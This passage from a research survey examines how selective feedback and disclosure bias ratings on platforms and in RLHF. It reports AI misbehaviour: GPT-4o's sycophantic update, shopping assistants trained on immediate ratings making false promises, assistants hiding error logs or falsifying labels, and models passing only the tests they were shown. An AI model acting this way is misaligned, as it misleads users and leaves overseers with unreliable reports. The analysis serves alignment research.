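The two-level design is wasteful because it explores just as much even when one option is obviously better. The *three-level* design, which Immorlica and colleagues analyze for two options, adjusts to the results even though the platform decides in advance whose ratings each user will see. It adds a middle level, in which each group of users sees only the ratings from its own set of focus groups. If one option is much better, it looks better in every set, and everyone in the middle level chooses it. If the options are close, luck makes each one look better in some sets, so the middle level splits and tries both many more times. Users in the third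 level see all the earlier ratings and can tell which option is better.

The *multi-level* design repeats this step to separate options that are closer and closer together. A simple tree would need too many groups at the bottom, so groups at higher levels share some of their older ratings. Extra groups collect ratings that the platform withholds from the next level and shows to later ones. The number of levels grows very slowly, as log(log T). No algorithm can beat √T regret in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, even if it could order users to try particular options. One version of the design lets every user see a substantial share of the past ratings.

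These growth rates apply to very large populations. The proof for the three-level design uses 2¹⁰ × log T groups in the middle level, with roughly T^(6/7) users in each. These groups fit into a population of T users only if T is above 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹. Much smaller constants may be enough, but the paper's simulations cover only the focus groups and don't test this. So far, only the two-level design looks practical.

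### What users have to get right

The designs assume that users roughly follow the average rating, rather than that they are Bayesian rational. Once a user has seen enough ratings of an option, their estimate of its success rate must be within 1 / (16√n) of the displayed average, where n is the number of ratings. If there are no ratings, the estimate must be at least one third, so that users don't dismiss an untried option. If there are some ratings but not enough, the estimate can be anything.

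Immorlica and colleagues call this model flexible, but it allows only a narrow range of estimates. After 100 ratings that average 70%, a user's estimate must lie between 69.4% and 70.6%, although chance alone typically moves such an average by more than four points. However, users who just compare the displayed averages satisfy the assumption exactly. Enke's neglectful subjects went wrong by averaging only the numbers they could see, but doing so is correct here. Ignoring sample size is also harmless once there are enough ratings.

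In the simulations, focus groups became much less efficient as users needed more ratings to overcome their first impressions. Leaks can do more damage, because if everyone hears about the experiences of a few early celebrities, all the groups can herd on the worse option. The number of celebrities needed for this grows only as √(log T). Sharing among friends or relatives does little harm if their circles are small and don't overlap much.

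Users may also object if they see a different average for the same restaurant on a friend's screen. Immorlica and colleagues expect large differences to be rare once each person sees many ratings, and suggest putting people who know each other in the same group. Their model assumes that every user leaves an honest rating, and they defer cases where reporting depends on the user's experience to future work.

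### Logs that cover only what the platform showed

Platforms train each new recommendation model on logs of how people reacted to the previous model's recommendations. These logs contain reactions only to what the previous model showed, a problem known as exposure bias. Suppose movies A and B are equally appealing, and 10% of the people who see either one click on it. The previous model showed A 9,000 times and B 1,000 times, so the log contains 900 clicks on A and 100 on B. A new model that ranks movies by total clicks will rank A above B and show it even more often, so the next log will favor A even more.

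Che and Hörner describe a feedback loop in search engines that they call entrenchment. Pages that past users found relevant get a high rank, which brings more visits and keeps the rank high. New pages go unnoticed, however relevant they are.

Dividing clicks by the number of displays corrects the movie example, because both movies then have a click rate of 10%. The platform can do this only if its log also includes the displays that nobody clicked. The correction fails if the old model showed each movie mainly to people who were likely to enjoy it, because their click rate doesn't represent everyone's. It also can't help with a movie that the platform never showed. It doesn't fix the estimate for the 70% option that failed on its first try either, since one failure in one display still gives a rate of 0%. A new model trained on that log would underrate the option just as the old users did.

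Showing items at random provides the missing data. If the platform shows a movie to a random 2% of visitors and records that probability, it can count each of their clicks as 50 to estimate how many clicks the movie would get if every visitor saw it. The estimate is right on average, though noisy when there are few clicks. Che and Hörner mention a similar proposal to shuffle some search results at random so that new pages get a chance. They warn that the shuffling must stay rare, or people will stop trusting the top results enough to try them.

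### What may carry over to AI raters

These studies are about customers, not raters, so the lessons for RLHF below are inferences. However, Banihashem and colleagues say their 2026 model could apply to people who use an AI system and share what works.

The most useful lesson is probably to choose the evidence that raters see without regard to its content. For a coding assistant, the testing software, rather than the assistant, could pick which results to display. In the earlier example with three tests, a rater who didn't account for selection could tell good systems from bad ones better with one random result than with a pass that the system had picked. Random choice removes the bias without requiring raters to know about hidden results or correct for them.

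The assistant must not know which tests the rater will see, or training could teach it to pass those and neglect the rest. Wen and colleagues' model learned to write programs that passed simple tests in much this way. Drawing the tests at random after the assistant has finished works as well as choosing them in advance, as long as the results don't affect the draw.

Developers should also be careful about showing raters one another's votes, because later raters may follow the early ones. Having raters judge separately before pooling their labels keeps their judgments independent, which is also the advantage of using separate focus groups.

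Persuading people to explore is less of a problem in RLHF, because a developer can pay raters to compare unpopular kinds of answers and can randomly assign a chatbot's users to different model versions. The problem remains when users choose models or prompting methods themselves, guided by other people's ratings.

Exposure bias is harder to avoid because thumbs ratings cover only the answers that the current chatbot gives. If training removes caveats because of a few early complaints, later ratings will contain little evidence that other users valued those caveats. Continuing to vary a small random share of answers would preserve that evidence, though some users would get worse answers.

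A fair sample can still be a poor guide to a single piece of work. If one of a program's 100 tests fails and a rater sees five results chosen at random, the rater has a 95% chance of not seeing the failure. A rater deciding whether to approve the program would learn more from a report that included the failure because of its content.

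## Who chooses to give feedback, and what they leave out

Users decide whether to leave ratings, although platforms control which ones people see. *(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure* (Bénabou and Vellodi, 2025) cites surveys in which only about 10% of consumers regularly leave reviews. Rating a product or a chatbot's answer discloses the user's experience, which they can withhold just as a seller can withhold a bad test result. They may even withhold it out of kindness to later users.

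### A well-meaning silence

In Bénabou and Vellodi's model, three people (here called Ana, Ben and Cara) decide in turn whether to try a product of unknown quality. Anyone who does not try it gets a payoff of 0. Anyone who tries it may get a chance to report the experience, and can then either report it truthfully or say nothing. People are selfish when deciding whether to try the product, but care only about those who come later when deciding whether to report.

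Suppose a good product is worth 1 on average and a bad one 0, and trying either costs 0.5. People then try the product if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. They start out thinking it is 60% likely to be good, so Ana tries it. The table shows what happens in 100 such cases.

| Ana's experience | Cases | Good products among them | Chance that the product is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 43 | 39 | 91% |
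| Mildly bad | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Terrible | 17 | 3 | 18% |

After a mildly bad experience, Ana puts the chance that the product is good at 45%. If she says so, Ben won't try it, and nobody will learn more about the product. If she stays silent and Ben tries it, he loses 0.05 on average. But he might have a good experience and report it, and Cara would then try the product too. The chance of a good experience is 65% if the product is good and 10% if it is bad, so by Ana's estimate Cara gains 0.45 × 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.55 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.119 from Ben's report.

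Suppose each person has an 80% chance of being able to report. If Ben can't, Cara tries the product without his advice and also loses 0.05 on average. Ana's silence is therefore worth

−0.05 + 0.8 × 0.119 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.035

Since this is above zero, Ana keeps quiet to give the product a second chance, even though this leaves Ben worse off. After a terrible experience she speaks up, because if she didn't, Ben would lose 0.32 on average and Cara would learn too little to make up for it. After a good experience, she has no reason to hide anything.

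Bénabou and Vellodi prove that this pattern is general. Whenever silence persuades someone to try a product they would otherwise avoid, the first person hides only the moderately bad experiences. In the example, Ana reports about 34 good experiences and 14 terrible ones. Good experiences make up 72% of the reports but only 43% of the cases, so the reports are extreme and too positive.

Ana is silent in the remaining 52 cases, either because she had no chance to report (20 cases) or because she hid a mildly bad experience (32 cases). Ben should therefore estimate the chance that the product is good as (20 × 0.60 + 32 × 0.45) / 52, or about 51%. Silence is mildly bad news, but he still tries the product. Silence is much better news than a terrible review because people here report the worst results, whereas managers in Dye's model can conceal them by staying silent.

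The omissions also do some good, since users as a group are best off in the model's equilibrium with the most hiding. But the omissions harm anyone who treats the reports as a fair sample of experiences, as a developer might when training on them.

### Why cheaper feedback can mean fewer reports

A platform can raise the chance α that a person is able to report by making feedback easier or paying for it. In the example, Ana gains 0.169 × α − 0.10 by staying silent after a mildly bad experience, so she stays silent only if α is above 59%. Below that, she reports the experience because Ben is too unlikely to be able to pass on what he learns.

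If the platform raises α from 55% to 65%, the number of reports falls from 55 per 100 cases to 39. Ten more people can report, but 26 people with mildly bad experiences now choose not to.

Above 83%, hiding stops working. Few people lack the chance to report, so silence lowers Ben's estimate below 50% and he doesn't try the product. In the full model, where experiences vary continuously, the range of hidden experiences first widens as α rises and then shrinks to nothing. While it is shrinking, a subsidy brings in more reports, but fewer people try the product.

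People also hide less about products that are very well established or close to failing. If Ben is barely willing to try a product, the slightest suspicion puts him off. If he is nearly certain it's good, he will probably try it anyway, and Ana's silence would only mislead Cara.

The model fits two patterns in online reviews that Bénabou and Vellodi cite: extreme ratings are more common than average ones, and the experiences people don't report are worse on average. But Bénabou and Vellodi acknowledge that the same patterns would appear if people simply liked to express strong opinions and preferred to say something nice. They also cite Hui, Klein and Stahl, who found that the bias can be positive or negative, depending on a firm's age and reputation.

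Ana's motive probably matters little for thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because chatbot ratings go to the developer, not to other users. It matters more for public reviews of AI products.

### A bad reputation can improve the reviews

People also select themselves before they have anything to report. In *Learning from Reviews*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) study buyers who know part of their own taste in advance. In one example, a free product is of low quality, tastes are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and only people with a taste above zero like the product. If everyone expects high quality, everyone takes it and half the reviews are positive. If everyone expects low quality, only people who will like it take it, so all the reviews are positive.

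A high-quality product in the same example would please everybody, so when expectations are low, the reviews are perfect whether the product is good or bad.

Bayesian readers can correct for this if they see the full history, because they can work out who would have bought the product at each point. They eventually learn the truth as long as some customers would buy the product even when its reputation is terrible. Most platforms show only a summary, such as the share of positive reviews. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a summary is enough if the shares for good and bad products always fall in separate ranges, whatever buyers expected. In the example, the bad product's share can be anything from 50% to 100% and the good product's is always 100%, so the ranges meet at 100%.

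Chatbot ratings could drift in the same way. If an update drives away people who dislike flattery, the remaining users may rate the chatbot more highly even though it has become worse for the original users. A developer who tracks only the overall thumbs-up rate would see an improvement. Knowing who gave the earlier ratings would help, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that information about past customers' tastes never slows learning.

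### What changes when a platform asks

The usual remedy is to ask more people for feedback. In October 2019 Steam, a large store for PC games, began prompting players to review a game after about three hours of play. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares reviews written just below and just above that playtime threshold, using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. After the change, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above the threshold as just below it. The gap between the two groups in the share of positive reviews also grew by 6.6 percentage points.

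The prompted ratings reacted much less to changes in opinion. Chen and colleagues compared them with reviews from the first two hours of play, before the prompt appears. Just above the threshold, the share of a month's change in these early reviews that carried over to the ratings fell from 73% to 18%. Just below it, the share fell only from 81% to 64%. The share of downturns above the threshold that changed a rating label with fixed cutoffs fell from 42% to 12%.

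This is partly arithmetic, because a small change in the log odds of praise against complaints moves R, the share of positive reviews, by R × (1 − R) times that change. The multiplier is 0.21 when 70% of reviews are positive and 0.09 when 90% are, so the same change in log odds moves the higher share less than half as far. The added reviews also responded about half as much as voluntary ones.

The larger number of reviews made up for most of this loss, and Chen and colleagues found no clear drop in the total information in the reviews. Failures that game developers publicly admitted still lowered the score by 2.9 points after the change, compared with 1.0 before. So a chatbot developer who starts prompting for ratings should expect higher and steadier scores and reset any alarm that depends on a fixed cutoff.

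### Thumbs from a small share of users

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that 0.5% to 5% of chatbot interactions receive explicit feedback. It also describes a product with 34% positive ratings but an estimated true satisfaction rate of 83%. Both figures come from an earlier filing by Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, so they are weak evidence about chatbots in general.

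A gap that large is possible if unhappy users are much more likely to respond. Let q be the share of users who are satisfied, r₊ the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied one does. Then

share of positive ratings = q × r₊ / [q × r₊ + (1 − q) × r₋]

For 83% satisfaction to look like 34%, dissatisfied users must be about 9.5 times as likely to respond.

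A developer can't tell from the ratings alone how the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users compare. Suppose 1,000 users each receive one answer, and 20 give a thumbs up and 30 a thumbs down. Those counts could arise if 400 users were satisfied and everyone had a 5% chance of responding. They could also arise if 800 were satisfied and 2.5% of them responded, compared with 15% of the others.

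Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections for uneven response rates on UltraFeedback, using an AI judge's scores in place of real satisfaction and simulating who would respond. True satisfaction was 62.5%, but only 26.2% of the simulated ratings were positive. Weighting each topic by its share of all conversations raised the estimate to 37.9%. A model that also assumed plausible response rates gave 54.8%, with a 95% range from 37.6% to 72.0%.

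That model assumed that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. Morandi and Viswanathan say operators can read such facts off a dashboard. But a dashboard shows the number of thumbs up and down, and in the example above the same counts fit a ratio of either 1 or 6. The assumed 7% also matched the average rate in the simulation. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the correction increased the error from 2.5 points to 12.5.

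A developer could measure response rates directly by asking a random sample of users about the last answer they received and following up with those who don't reply.

People's reasons for volunteering also affect what they contribute. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares two public collections of chatbot conversations. Contributors to LMSYS-chat-1M visited Chatbot Arena to evaluate models, while contributors to WildChat shared their conversations in return for free access. The LMSYS conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and poorly defined tasks. WildChat is closer to everyday use.

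Meta gives thumbs ratings only a supporting role in training its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes user signals as noisy even after extensive filtering, and Meta uses trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. Predicted thumbs-up reactions help select training examples, along with the predicted chance that the user will reply within ten minutes. Meta can see whether the user replied in every conversation, so that signal doesn't depend on who volunteers a rating. But it measures engagement, and a person may keep talking to a chatbot that is bad for them.

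### The GPT-4o update: who responded, or what they liked?

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributing to a bad result. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company gave more weight to those users, and later called this the wrong decision.

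Thumbs data can favor flattery because users are more satisfied with it or because satisfied users are more likely to rate it. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with a flattering answer, 70% are satisfied with a frank one, and 6% of dissatisfied users rate either answer. If 4% of satisfied users rate the flattering answer but only 2% rate the frank one, the difference in response rates alone gives the flattering answer 61% positive ratings and the frank one 44%.

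Now suppose that 2% of satisfied users respond in both cases, but 82% of all users are satisfied with the flattering answer and 70% with the frank one. The ratings are then 60% and 44% positive, almost the same as before, but this time the gap exists because people like flattery.

Feedback from a representative sample of users would fix the first problem but not the second, for which a developer would need a different kind of judgment, such as an independent check of whether the answer was true or a rating from the same user weeks later.

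The evidence that people like flattery is stronger than the evidence that flattered people give feedback more often. Anthropic's 2023 analysis found a preference for agreement in comparison data, where raters have less freedom to choose what they rate. OpenAI's pre-release tests also measured how people used the model, which covers those who never press a feedback button. If usage was among the encouraging results, selective feedback can't fully explain them, but OpenAI did not publish a breakdown.

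In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a later statement, it added plans for sycophancy tests and an optional trial phase for people who want to give feedback. The trial could catch problems earlier, but its participants would be another self-selected group. OpenAI didn't disclose in either statement what share of users rate answers, how those users differ from others, or how much weight their ratings had in training. Without this information, outsiders can't estimate how much of the update's sycophancy came from selection.

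### Feedback meant to steer the model

Some people may shape their feedback to influence the model. Suppose a system averages five ratings between 0 and 1. Four raters say 0.5, and the fifth thinks the right value is 0.6. An honest rating of 0.6 would bring the average to only 0.52, so the fifth rater can get the result they want by giving a 1 instead, which brings the average to 0.6.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose giving more weight to raters who prove accurate. Each rater states a probability x that customers will prefer answer A to answer B. The system later learns which answer they preferred, with y = 1 for A and y = 0 for B, and updates the rater's weight:

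new weight = old weight × [1 − k × average of (x − y)²]

The constant k sets how much an error reduces a rater's weight. A rater who believes the probability is 70% and reports 70% has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 100% has an expected squared error of 0.30. With k = 0.1, after 100 rounds the honest rater can expect about 2.5 times the weight of an equally well-informed exaggerator.

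Under this rule, the system's total loss compared with relying on the best single rater grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, while under simple averaging it can grow in direct proportion to that number. Taking the median also fails, because raters who want their own value to be chosen can all settle on the same arbitrary number.

The proof assumes that raters want as much weight as possible, not a particular outcome. A rater who cares about one political topic might give up future weight to get the outcome they want on it. The rule also requires the developer to learn what customers actually preferred, and if that information comes from volunteers, it has the same selection problem. Hao and Duan tested the rule only on randomly generated preferences.

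*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a system can learn from a user whose aims differ from its own. The user sends a dataset that the system can't verify, and the system uses it to set a model parameter. The best value for the system, w, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the user's data reveal it. The user prefers w + b. Both sides know this, so the system discounts what the user reports.

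Precise reports aren't credible, because the user would always overstate w. But the user may still be able to say whether w is low or high. Suppose "low" means below some cutoff t. The system responds with the middle of the range, t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". A user whose w is exactly t must be indifferent between the two, so the user's ideal value, t + b, must lie halfway between them:

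t + b = (1 + 2t) / 4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b

If b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the system sets the parameter to 0.15 or 0.65. If b is 0.25 or more, there is no cutoff above zero, and the system ignores the report. With several parameters, the report can still be informative when the conflict is larger. If the system's beliefs are symmetric in every direction, the user can always report credibly on matters where the two agree.

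The result depends on the user's bias being known. Standard RLHF treats labels as accurate, so if one user's report alone set the parameter, that user could overstate it by b and get exactly what they wanted. Among thousands of raters, one person's exaggeration has little effect, but an organized group could have much more influence, especially on topics that few other people rate.

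## When raters need more information, and when less serves them better

The most direct remedy for selective disclosure is to show raters more information, such as the full test log or what happened after a user followed the advice. This takes time and money, and in some experiments people made worse judgments when they had more information.

### Rating after the outcome

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat is rating the benefit they expect, given what the conversation led them to believe. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the conversation's *foresight value*. The *hindsight value* is the benefit predicted by a separate model of the world, which the assistant's words don't affect. Because the assistant can raise the foresight value by making promises, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) simulates the outcome and shows it to the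 rater before asking for a judgment.

Suppose a customer wants an 8K television. Buying a set is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The assistant praises a set without 8K, leaving the customer 90% sure that it has 8K. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Now suppose the customer sees a simulated outcome before rating, and the simulator wrongly reports 8K one time in ten. The purchase's average value in the simulation is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so the assistant does better by admitting that the set lacks 8K.

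Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because the assistant can't influence the simulator's mistakes. This is right for moderate errors, but if the simulator wrongly reported 8K more than half the time, training would again reward the false promise. The assistant can also learn to exploit errors it can't influence, for instance by favoring products whose faults the simulator tends to miss.

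The simulation also has to stop after some number of steps, N. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping there can misstate the difference between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where R is the gap between the best and worst reward in a single step. With γ = 0.9, the error is at most 3.1 × R after ten steps and 0.05 × R after 50. The proof assumes that the steps the rater sees are accurate.

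In the experiments, Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose which of two stores' assistants it preferred. In the main version, called partial hindsight, the customer learned only about the item they had bought. The researchers scored each purchase by its true utility: −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-2-7b reached an average utility of −0.71 when trained on immediate ratings and 0.18 when trained with partial hindsight. When Llama-2-7b simulated the outcomes instead of Llama-3.1-70B, utility was still 0.12.

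Two hundred people then shopped with one of two trained versions of Llama-3-8b.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the ratings in the first row would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants.

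Partial hindsight is still selective, because it leaves out the products the customer didn't buy. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight presented the $950 model as the only suitable one. The customer would later learn that the racks did adjust and have no reason to complain, although the true utility was only 770 / 950 = 0.81. In the study with real shoppers, people who didn't buy anything received no further information, so they could not use their second ratings to penalize an assistant for talking them out of a good purchase.

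### When the simulated person is wrong

RLHS simulates both people and products. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with 30 real people in each of ten scenarios. It preferred the same store as the majority in every scenario, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But these people had been told what they needed, so the check could not test whether the simulation captures someone who gradually loses interest.

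Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, tested this with 2,790 real sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and an AI judge scored both that message and the customer's real one from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 higher than the real ones for people who eventually bought and 0.40 higher for people who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers.

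This bias would not cancel out in comparisons, because it varies with the customer and the assistant's tactics. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones, so an assistant trained on the simulation could learn to push too hard. Telling the simulator it could lose interest made it more reluctant overall, but in the wrong places, and barely changed the gap between buyers and non-buyers.

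Simulated raters are also too generous. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' ratings with those of 451 people who carried out customer-service tasks with an AI agent. GPT-5.1's overall scores were higher than the human scores by 18% of the rating scale.

Developers can wait for real outcomes instead of simulating them. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 71 of 182 conversations a second time. When their trust in an answer changed, it mostly fell, often after they had checked other sources. The sample is very small, and it leaves out advice that didn't lead to an event the extension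 could detect.

### A few informed judgments among many cheap ones

Few developers can afford to have an expert read the full log behind every answer. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between accurate labels at $1 each and unreliable ones at $0.10. The prices are notional, and the unreliable labels came from a small language model. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, to answer questions with two possible answers, using the unreliable labels first and then the accurate ones.

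| Budget | Share of labels that should be cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

It is better to buy cheap labels first, because even unreliable ones teach the model what the task is. Once adding more no longer helps, the remaining money is better spent on accurate labels. With a budget of $257, the best mix is roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 accurate ones, which splits the money about evenly. More capable models needed fewer examples. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on a different test with only ten, which suggests that a few well-informed judgments may be quite effective with current models. However, these tests measured how well training brings out knowledge a model already has, and conveying raters' values may take more examples.

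Cheap labels are riskier when all the raters read summaries with the same omission. The accurate labels then have to correct a habit the model has learned as well as add detail, and Mallen and Belrose did not test how many accurate labels that would take.

They did find that at $257, using the accurate labels on the cases where the partly trained model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. This could fail for omissions. If thousands of labels have taught a model that summaries without caveats are good, it will be confident about such summaries and won't flag them for an expert. Choosing some cases at random avoids this problem.

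Researchers can also use a random sample to estimate the size of the bias. Suppose raters approve 60% of 10,000 answers after reading only the summaries. Experts with the full logs then judge a random 200 of those answers, rejecting 24 that the raters had approved and approving 8 that the raters had rejected. That is a net loss of 16 approvals in 200, or 8 percentage points, so the estimated informed approval rate is 52%, with a standard error of about three points. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) likewise treat uncollected accurate labels as missing data. Their method learns how to split a budget between accurate labels and cheaper pairwise preferences, and they prove that its estimates are the most precise possible as the data grow.

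### When an assistant with the same goals would hide something

More information can also make raters less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI assistant's judgment along with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on cases the AI got wrong. The supporting material seems to have made the wrong judgments more persuasive.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant would ever hide information for a person's own good. In their model, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows their own values, and each may see only part of what happens. The assistant *interferes with observations* if another available action would have shown the person more, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One view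 shows more than another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the true situation.

An assistant that shares the person's goals has no motive to hide errors. Suppose a CUDA installation works half the time, and running an experiment afterward gains 1 if it worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. This assistant therefore turns logging on, whereas RLHF taught the assistant in the earlier CUDA example to discard its error messages.

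An assistant may still hide things to pass on what only it knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the person's other software. If it can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The assistant has no such reason to hide anything if it knows nothing that the person couldn't also see, or if it can explain itself freely. Even without messages, a person who knows the assistant's rule loses no information that matters, because the shortened list shows which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's overall rule doesn't interfere, even if its individual actions do.

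An assistant might also distort information to learn what a person prefers. For example, a person might be choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose for them between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors. If the assistant mislabels one of the two as a graphics machine, it can learn the preference from the person's choice. This is falsification, not just selective disclosure. It is unnecessary if the person can state the preference or plays optimally, but optimal play here would mean using the choice between two ordinary machines as a prearranged code, which few people would do.

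The remaining motive is to make a decision easier for someone who makes mistakes. For example, a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A full manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, so the better setting's expected value is 4. The person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using the apparent difference in value instead of the difference in scores.

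| What the person reads | Apparent difference | Chance of picking the better setting | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, low stakes | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, high stakes | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual gives an average of (0.73 + 6.99) / 2 = 3.86, slightly less than the summary. Better communication would not change this, because neither side has private knowledge to share. The motive disappears only if the person always picks the better option.

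Emmons and colleagues say the summary does better because the manual is more complicated and easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include reading effort. In the formula, the summary does better because it hides when the stakes are low, so the person never gets careless. The paper's experiments used only simulated choosers, so they don't show whether real people behave this way. In the simulations, an assistant with more private knowledge gained more by hiding products from the chooser. When the chooser was close to random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product.

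The summary helps the person choose, but it would be worse than the manual for training a reward model. After reading the manual, people's choices reveal a difference of 1 in one case and 7 in the other. After reading the summary, they pick the better setting 98.2% of the time in both cases, so a reward model would infer a difference of 4 each time and would not learn which mistakes matter most.

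### A threshold for showing more

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, give a rule for deciding when extra information is worth showing. For a case x, let r₀(x) be a typical person's chance of error without the information and r₁(x) their chance of error with it. The value of the information is

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

If the budget allows showing the information in 30% of cases, the best policy is to show it in the 30% where its value is highest, leaving out any case where the value is negative. If the information helps in only 20% of cases, the best policy is to show it only in those cases and leave the rest of the budget unused.

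The same person can't judge a case afresh both with and without the information, so the researchers estimated the two error rates from different people. They tested the resulting policy on data from past experiments in which people sorted legitimate emails from fraudulent ones, or identified noisy images, with and without AI advice.

| Task | Accuracy, never shown advice | Accuracy, always shown advice | Best result with the learned policy |
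|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 79% | 76% | 81%, with a 30% budget |
| Images | 77% | 85% | 86%, with a 90% budget |

On the emails, always showing the advice was worse than never showing it. A simpler policy that showed advice whenever a classifier was unsure never beat showing none, because advice doesn't necessarily help in hard cases. The learned policy's gain was small, about four of the 200 test emails, and with larger budgets the policy did slightly worse than showing no advice. Estimation errors can make the policy worse than never showing advice, though Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse.

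They then ran two user studies with 545 people, one for each task. Each participant judged 20 items and could see advice on at most six or 14 of them. For half the participants, the learned policy decided when to show the advice, and the others asked for it when they wanted it. On the images, the policy's group was more accurate, at 80% against 77%. On the emails, the two groups did about equally well, at 82% and 83%.

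The email participants followed 96% of the advice they had asked for but only 85% of the advice they hadn't. If the policy's group had always followed the advice it saw, its accuracy would have been 85%. People may resist help they didn't request. But those who ask for advice are probably already inclined to take it, so the study doesn't prove that asking caused the difference.

### Telling raters where to look

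A developer can narrow what raters consider without removing any information. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does this for robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug upright but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The robot identifies the neglected feature and asks the teacher to compare two movements that differ in it. Before each question, the robot can also tell the teacher which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on that feature.

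In simulations, choosing the questions this way improved the learned reward by 13% over a standard method after five questions. In a study with 12 people, the better-chosen questions and the request to focus each improved the result after ten questions, and they worked better together. Participants also found the questions easier when they knew what to focus on. However, the study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which a real robot would have to work out and might get wrong.

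Focusing raters on one feature loses information about trade-offs. Suppose answer A's greater accuracy adds 2 points to a rater's preference for it over answer B, and its poorer clarity subtracts 1. A rater who weighs both has a net preference of 1 point for A and chooses it 73% of the time, while a rater who judges only clarity chooses it 27% of the time. A reward model trained to treat the second rater's labels as overall verdicts will score B higher. Merker and colleagues avoid this mistake by having the learning algorithm ignore the other features when it interprets a judgment of one feature. The algorithm then learns the value of clarity correctly, but still doesn't learn whether accuracy matters more.

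This limit appeared in the simulations, where the standard method performed worse in the long run with the request to focus added, even when the request named the right feature. The simulated teachers already took every feature into account, so they had less to gain from guidance than real people do. Some human participants felt the limit too. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance everything. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not yet tested this.

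### Who decides what to leave out

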